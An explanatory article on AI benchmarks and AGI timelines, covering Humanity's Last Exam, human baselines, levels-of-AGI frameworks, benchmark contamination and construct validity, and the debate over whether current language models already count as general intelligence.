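# Timelines to human-level AI, and why high test scores are not the same as general intelligence

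## What do "benchmark", "human-level" and "general intelligence" mean?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). No existing test settles whether a system has reached AGI, but forecasters still publish timelines for it. A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will arrive.

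Much of the evidence behind those dates comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and, more recently, search the web and run code. They now equal or beat people on many benchmarks. People disagree about how close this puts them to human ability overall, and much of the disagreement comes from using words loosely.

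### How a benchmark works

Humanity's Last Exam is a good example of a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025 and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They built it because leading models scored above 90% on popular older tests, so those tests could no longer be used to tell the models apart.

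Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another requires knowing how many pairs of tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Every question needed a short answer that a grader could check and a quick web search would not find.

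The organisers then tested each question on several leading models of the time and discarded those the models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Expert reviewers narrowed these to a public set of 2,500, of which 41% are mathematics questions. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that do well only because their developers tuned them to the public questions.

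Scoring is mostly automated. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a second model checks that answer against the stored one, allowing for differences of form such as a fraction instead of a decimal. The main score is the percentage of correct answers. The model also outputs a confidence rating, which testers can compare with its accuracy.

The exam's organisers kept only questions that the models of the day got wrong, and they acknowledge that this made low initial scores inevitable. They also warn against drawing conclusions from small changes in scores near zero.

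Scoring rules can also affect results a great deal. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, refused to answer 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, looked at how several testers handled such refusals. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model answered in its place, but its standing dropped significantly when testers counted a refusal as a failure.

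### Human-level compared with whom?

Calling a score "human-level" requires a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The choice of group can determine whether a model's score counts as human-level.

Whether an AI is "human-level" on a test depends on which people it is compared with. For example, on a hypothetical chemistry test, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, might average 35%, chemistry graduates 60%, and working chemists with a search engine and an hour per question 85%. An AI that scores 65% would be far above the crowd workers, slightly above the graduates and well below the working chemists.

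Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and reporting what percentage of them it outperforms. This is a sensible way to compare an AI with people at large, but a poor way to judge whether it can stand in for a specialist, because a system could beat 99% of such a sample at chemistry and still know less than almost any chemist.

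An earlier Google DeepMind paper with several of the same authors, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), instead compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how ambiguous the word "expert" can be. Its results table lists only models, and its experts are the people who wrote and reviewed the questions, each in their own field. A scholar of Biblical Hebrew would probably do badly on the question about hummingbirds, so a model might score higher than any living person but lower than a panel of specialists.

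Test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. Time limits also matter, because people who get ten minutes for a hard problem are taking a different test from people who get a week. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to measure the machine's speed, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

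Tools can shift a score by several points. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic had to block websites that discuss the exam and check the transcripts for answers the model had looked up.

It isn't obvious which tools the people should have, either. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where the useful comparison is with a driver using modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace.

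Published benchmarks often leave these details out, and several groups have tried to improve how they are reported. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards 10 points for a human score alone and 15 for a score with an explanation of how the testers got it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks developers to give the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any important differences between the human test and the AI's.

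### One task, most tasks, whole jobs

Even with a perfect baseline, "human-level" can mean that an AI matches people at one task, matches them at most cognitive tasks, or can replace them in whole jobs. People often use evidence for the weakest of these claims to support the strongest.

Computers have matched people at single tasks for decades. IBM's Deep Blue did so at chess in the 1990s. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but does nothing else. Ability limited to one task is called narrow. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for.

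"AGI" roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but authors set the bar at different levels. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions of AGI, including one that requires the AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Two forecasters could therefore give dates many years apart only because they define AGI differently.

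The claim about whole jobs is closest to the definition in the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jobs are hard to test because much of the work isn't clearly defined in advance. Testers mostly give models separate problems with known answers. People at work often have to find out what the problem is, whether it has a solution and when to give up, as Science News pointed out in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

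Morris and colleagues note that an AI could do most paid work and still lack abilities that may have no clear market price, such as emotional intelligence. They also note that law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system out of a job. Slow replacement of workers is therefore weak evidence about what the AI can do.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold for general intelligence with a grid. One axis is performance, which is how well a system does compared with skilled adults. The other is generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well.

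| Level | Bar | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
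| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches across most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few tasks does not raise its rating. ChatGPT in 2023 was already Competent at short essays and simple code, but they put it at Level 1 because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

The grid shows how far apart the definitions are. "Levels of AGI" places most older ideas of AGI at Level 2, which means matching a median skilled adult, and OpenAI's definition closer to Level 4, which means matching the top 1%.

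The grid does not include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, beyond guessing that the share will be very high and probably not 100%. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. They instead use five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

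The placements in the table are now out of date. Mathematics was a weak spot in 2023, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

This progress has been uneven. Many writers call a system's ability "jagged" when it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find similar or easier. Jagged ability makes it hard to assign a system any single level. The writer Ethan Mollick settled on "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", for Claude Fable 5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

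To account for this unevenness, Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system separately on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and publishing the whole profile instead of a single level. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Several of the ten faculties do not have good tests yet.

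### The gap between scores and ability

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%, from OpenAI's o1. By January 2026 the record was 38.3%, as Riemer and Peter (2026) noted in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 64.7% with tools, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* summary page. The first scores were low partly because of how the organisers picked the questions. Tools added only about eight points to Mythos Preview's score, so most of the improvement must have other causes.

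Scores like these may not predict how well a model does ordinary professional work. Riemer and Peter warn that a model that scores very high on the exam might still perform poorly on the tasks a user needs done. They add that the results are almost no help in choosing a model for project management or customer service, because so many of the questions are about mathematics and science.

The gap is the difference between what a system's benchmark scores suggest it can do and what it can do in general. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, may explain part of this gap. The exam's makers wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI. Still, an eightfold rise in scores in under two years is evidence of progress, and the abilities that the exam misses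 may also be improving quickly.

If test scores overstate what AI can do, people may rely on it for work it cannot do safely. People who notice this and start ignoring the scores may also dismiss real dangers from systems that can cause harm without general intelligence.

Engineers were studying the first of these problems long before language models existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there isn't time to switch it on.

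Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability on the task at hand justifies. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite error is distrust, which led some paper-mill operators to reject automated controllers that could have helped them.

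Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability on each task. This is hard to achieve when the system's ability is uneven. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a machine does. Someone who watches a model prove a theorem and then trusts it just as much with a legal brief shows very little functional specificity.

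## Why does a human-level score on a test not show human-level intelligence?

A person who does very well on a hard exam is usually good at many other things too. That assumption is much less safe for a machine, because it can get the same score in ways no person could. AI researchers first ran into this problem with chess.

### Chess and the first-step fallacy

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A year later Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw announced that they had written a chess program. They added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the missing problem-solving power. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these hopes with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The program lost its last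 official match, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Chess looked like a good test of intelligence because people use many abilities to play it. Newell listed reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning among them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet writes that many people in the 1970s thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. If so, building a chess champion would have required building most of a mind.

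Dreyfus saw the same pattern of quick early success followed by a stall across the field. The Logic Theorist program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, but its successors had trouble with less tidy problems. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary, and mostly learned how complicated language is. When two researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

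Dreyfus also predicted that programs which count out moves would fail wherever a player needs a sense of the whole board. That prediction held up poorly. A chess program later beat Dreyfus himself, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after Simon predicted that a program would do so within ten. The AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

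But Deep Blue's win supported the argument that climbing a tree is not progress toward reaching the moon. Chollet notes that the engineers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without most of the abilities on Newell's list.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), describes four fallacies about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. This is also known as the first-step fallacy, a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell notes that Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 were each greeted as a first step toward something much bigger.

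Two other items on the list also affect how people read test scores. One is the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers found championship chess easier than walking down a crowded pavement, so the difficulty of an exam for people says little about what a machine needs to pass it. The other is the habit of naming programs and tests after human abilities. Once a system beats the human baseline on something called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines about machines that understand language are almost guaranteed. (The last fallacy is that intelligence sits entirely in the brain and owes nothing to the body.)

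The first-step objection is harder to apply to today's systems than to Deep Blue, which only played chess. A language model that does mathematics can also write code and summarise a contract, and improvement on many tasks at once might really be movement along a continuum toward general intelligence. To judge that, it helps to know more exactly what we can infer from a single score.

### A simple model of a test score

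Psychologists often split a test score into parts:

score = λ·g + s + error

Here g is general ability, which helps on many different tests, and s is skill specific to this test, such as familiarity with its question style. The number λ (lambda) is how strongly the score depends on g, and the error is luck on the day.

Suppose g and test scores are both standardised, so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Someone who scores +2 then does better than about 98% of people. Suppose also that λ is 0.8, which would make this a good test. The best prediction of a person's g is λ times their score, so someone who scores +2 has a predicted g of +1.6. The prediction is lower than the score because some high scorers were lucky or have a knack for this particular test. The person's true g will typically differ from the prediction by about 0.6.

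Suppose a machine takes the same test after practising on huge numbers of similar items, and the practice raised its average s by 2. A machine with a g of 0 would then be expected to score 0.8 × 0 + 2 = 2. A score of +2, which beats 98% of people and predicted a g of +1.6 in a person, therefore predicts a g of about 0 in the machine, which is the level of an average person.

The prediction changes a lot with what one assumes about the machine:

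| Assumption about a machine that scores +2 | Predicted g |
|---|---|
| It resembles a person in every relevant way | +1.6 |
| Practice raised its average s by 1 | +0.8 |
| Practice raised its average s by 2 | 0 |
| An awkward answer format lowered its average s by 1 | +2.4 |
| No effect on s, but machines average 3 units below people in g | +0.5 |
| No effect on s, but machines average 3 units above people in g | +2.7 |

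All these figures assume that g, s and error are independent and follow bell curves, and that λ is the same for machines as for people. The first four rows also assume that g is spread among machines just as it is among people, which there is no good reason to believe. People vary around a human average because they share a biology and, roughly, an upbringing, and an AI model shares neither. Machines may also have nothing that corresponds to g.

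In reality, testers also don't know how much the practice raised s. Suppose their best guess is 2, but the true figure could easily be 1 or 3 (a standard deviation of 1). Each extra point of score then raises the predicted g by only 0.4, half as much as before. A company that keeps its training data secret therefore makes its scores less informative, even if it did nothing improper.

### How a score can rise without general ability

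The simplest way for a model's test score to rise without a gain in general intelligence is contamination, meaning that the training data included test items or material close to them. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, where benchmark questions often appear. The model may have seen the exact question and answer, or only a partial solution on a forum.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. When other researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind, scores fell significantly, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. Bean and colleagues think test questions are likely to get into training data even when developers act in good faith. They recommend that test makers keep some questions private and include a "canary string", a unique piece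 of text that helps developers find the test in their data and remove it.

Developers can also train toward a test without using its questions, either by training the model on similar ones or by keeping only the methods that raise the score. Bean and colleagues argue that, over enough rounds, selecting methods this way has much the same effect as contamination.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Chollet points out that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within a few days, strategies that beat it reliably. No human could practise for 45,000 years, so people don't have to allow for that much practice when they judge human players.

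A third cause is shortcuts in the questions. If the writers of a multiple-choice test tend to make the correct option the longest, a model can score well by picking the longest option. Mitchell describes this as learning associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, and says that many language benchmarks allowed it. Chollet notes that image recognition systems have relied on surface textures.

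Some shortcuts come from the way people set exams. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Testers can partly separate these causes. Fresh questions of the same type will expose memorised answers. Rewording the old questions will expose some shortcuts, since a change of phrasing that no person would notice can change a model's answer. Neither check is much good at detecting heavy practice on one type of problem, because the practice also helps with fresh and reworded questions of that type. Testers need a different type of problem to detect it.

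### Why a test that works for people may not work for machines

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists establish this for human tests partly by checking that scores predict other things people value, such as success at school. That evidence comes entirely from human test-takers, so it doesn't necessarily apply to machines, whose scores on the same test may be meaningless.

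For example, someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head has an extraordinary working memory, so we could reasonably expect them to do well at other demanding mental tasks. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication instantly but can do almost nothing else. In the model above, λ might be substantial for people and zero for calculators, in which case a calculator's score would carry no information about g.

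Chollet gives the same explanation for chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. An engineer can instead write the skill into a program, or supply enough training data that the program needs very little ability to generalise. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast table of game situations with a good move for each, and looks up the nearest match. With enough data, it could master any video game but would be useless at everything else.

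Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks. A fair measurement has to account for the knowledge the system started with, the experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from that experience. Suppose two systems both learn to solve 90% of a new kind of puzzle, one after 20 practice puzzles and the other after 20,000. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but if they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

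On this view, skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task consists of learning many new skills. Chollet built his ARC benchmark on that principle, using small visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. But accuracy on ARC doesn't capture efficiency, which has differed more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the concern that ARC may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

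A more basic objection to defining intelligence this way is that most people who ask about human-level AI want to know what it can do, and don't much care how it learned. If a model diagnosed patients as well as a good doctor, it would matter little to them that it had needed to read more medical text than a thousand doctors could read in their lifetimes. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, and says that other definitions of intelligence may be valid.

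Learning efficiency matters most when the tasks can't be known in advance, because developers can't prepare a system for a task nobody has thought of. General intelligence has to cover such tasks. But a system prepared for enough known tasks might cover so much of what people do that truly new tasks would rarely come up. Chollet's argument doesn't rule this out.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability at all?

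Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure general intelligence. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms hold odd, arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. A general benchmark has the same problem, because somebody has to choose a finite set of items, and the choice reflects what was convenient and familiar.

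ImageNet is a huge set of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. But its makers took their categories from an English word database that other researchers had built for a different purpose, and about 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers narrowed these down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The final tasks did not systematically cover the skills a linguist would list, and largely missed how people use context to work out what a speaker means. In 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called a model's win on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

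Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but want each one to test a specific, clearly described task. They want researchers to study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors and writing deliberately difficult cases. They don't think a bigger benchmark would help, because no benchmark can include everything.

This last claim seems too strong. Every test is a finite sample, including the driving test and the medical licensing exam, and people still draw useful conclusions from them. But the sample has to represent the wider set of tasks it came from, and the more damaging part of the criticism is that benchmark makers mostly haven't tried to make theirs representative.

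Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, checked how common such weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model. Then 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

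| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

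Even when a paper defined its target, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. "Reasoning" was the most common target, at 18.5% of benchmarks, and researchers disagree on what counts as reasoning. The low figure for statistics also makes scores harder to compare. On a test with 200 questions, chance alone can easily move a model's score by three percentage points, more than the margin behind many claims that one model has overtaken another.

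The review covers only papers at major academic conferences, so it misses many benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves, and it stops at 2024. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. A test that gets a poor mark can still be useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, despite its contamination, but they object when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

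### An unsafe inference can still have a true conclusion

None of this shows that AI systems lack general intelligence. In the worked example, the machine's predicted g fell from +1.6 to 0 only because of the assumption that practice had raised s by 2. Without evidence of contamination, heavy practice or shortcuts in a particular case, a critic has no basis for choosing 2 over 0, and has shown only that the score doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent.

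Scores can also understate what a machine can do. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review required answers in a structured format that is itself difficult for some models. Claude Fable 5's refusals on Humanity's Last Exam also lowered its score when testers counted them as failures. Anyone who adjusts scores down to account for training should be equally willing to adjust them up for obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

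Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test which fails to support a broad claim about a system may still support a narrow one. They take the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the world's best school-age mathematicians. From this one could conclude that the system will also do well on textbook linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first conclusion is a small inference and probably safe. The second needs far more support, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems reveal little about those.

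### Open mathematical problems

The best evidence that AI systems don't just memorise answers is that they have solved problems nobody had solved before, whose answers can't have been in the training data. They solved several such problems in 2026, including the most famous one in mathematics.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, published in Quanta Magazine in October 2026, reported that AI had proved a weaker version and that human experts had been able to understand the argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model, Claude.

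Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically from the definitions and earlier results (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis.

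These results rule out two of the three ways to inflate a score. There was no stored answer to recall, and a lucky guess or a clue in the wording is not enough to pass a check of every step. This proof is evidence against the claim that language models only repeat what they have read.

Heavy practice is harder to rule out. Because a program can check proofs automatically, developers can give a model an almost unlimited supply of mathematical practice with reliable marking. Mathematics is therefore one of the easiest fields in which to gain skill through extensive training, as Chollet describes. Solving new problems doesn't prove general intelligence either, since Deep Blue found good moves in positions that nobody had ever recorded but could only play chess.

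It is also unclear how much of the solution to credit to Claude. By his own account, as MoveTheNeedle.news reports, Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. If an expert mathematician chose the direction for one exam candidate, that candidate's score would not be comparable with everyone else's. Exam scores also reflect failures, whereas failed attempts on open problems rarely make the news.

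Alpöge's attempt at a version of the proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A human mathematician who proved the hypothesis would almost certainly be able to explain the main idea to colleagues. People tend to assume that anyone who can find a proof can also explain it, because human mathematicians usually can.

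The comparison with Deep Blue is imperfect, because IBM built Deep Blue only for chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming, writing and research. Its contribution to the proof is strong evidence of real mathematical ability, and a good reason to take seriously the idea that this ability extends to other fields. How far it extends depends on how well the same model does at tasks that have little in common with mathematics and can't be marked automatically.

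## Do high scores on many different tests add up to general intelligence?

Today's language models pass law exams, solve chemistry problems, write working programs and hold conversations. The best argument that human-level AI already exists starts from this breadth.

### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that current language models are already AGI in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (*Nature*, February 2026). They take AGI to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

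The article first drops requirements that no person meets. According to an account of it by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every possible task, work the way a brain does or exceed human ability. A historian who can't do calculus, for example, still has general intelligence.

They then judge machines as people judge each other. We judge whether a colleague understands something by what they say and do, not by looking inside their head. The evidence builds up without any single test settling the matter.

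Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, which Alan Turing's imitation game tests by asking whether a machine can pass as human in a text chat. In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The middle tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues claimed only that AI had reached the lower two tiers, and noted that few people reach the third. Nine months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so AI may now have some claim to the top tier.

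They also answer the usual objections, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces several of them. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. Models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, and we would call it intelligent if it had answered every question correctly.

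### Are sceptics moving the bar?

Chen and colleagues also complain that critics demand more of machines than they would of any individual person. People stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence once a computer won, and they have done the same with the Turing test.

In *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, Pesce (2026) argues that testers keep having to replace their tests for AI for the same reasons that human intelligence has resisted measurement for 150 years, and that this difficulty is itself proof that AGI has arrived. This doesn't follow, because tests can also become useless for machines that lack general intelligence. Every pocket calculator gets full marks in arithmetic, for example, so arithmetic tests are useless for comparing them.

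It can be fair to change the test for general intelligence after a machine passes it. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test. The change is unfair if critics can't say what the machine still fails to do, or if most people would fail the new test. Critics would be more convincing if they named the next test in advance and said what result would change their minds.

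### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short response in Nature. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the longer version. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of claims about language models.

They first argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this with success on known tasks. The original meaning was demanding, but so is "almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do". Daniel Story objects more convincingly, in a comment on Daily Nous, that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes a similar slip from "general intelligence"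 to "AGI". A ten-year-old has general intelligence, but an AI with the abilities of a ten-year-old would not match adults at most cognitive tasks.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues then argue that benchmarks are easy to game. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. This example seriously weakens the lowest tier of evidence but affects the middle tier much less, because a model can't win an olympiad medal that way. Their stronger example is a study in which models stayed accurate on medical questions even after researchers removed key information, and became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that can still answer without the necessary information is probably using a shortcut.

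Their economic evidence is weak. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, and both productivity and returns depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons could do it with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. Chen and colleagues can reply that intelligence doesn't have to work the way it does in humans, but the process still matters for predicting whether a system will keep giving good answers on unfamiliar tasks.

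The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that good output alone can't establish intelligence, because a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence at all. Chollet's program, with its table of game situations, is a similar case. The argument is logically correct, but it is less of a worry for a system that solves open problems.

The evidence in the reply that best answers Chen and colleagues on their own terms comes from a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This is a difference in behaviour, and almost every cognitive task involves recognising when you don't know something.

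Finally, they say current systems lack persistent goals, long chains of reasoning, and reliable performance on new kinds of task without human help. They dismiss the mathematical results of the time as quick recombinations of known methods, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because few people had tried them. That dismissal doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge's guidance was a form of human help. Whether intelligence needs goals of its own is still disputed. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that the Oracle of Delphi comparison simply assumes it doesn't.

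### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

If benchmarks measured unrelated skills, a model's score on one would not help predict its score on another. Psychologists have studied for over a century whether people's scores on different mental tests are related. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise this pattern with a single general factor, g, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

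In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. The scores correlated at 0.73 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

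Other datasets show the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. A similar analysis by the research group Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found a large general factor and a smaller second one that separated out models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which were the clearest examples.

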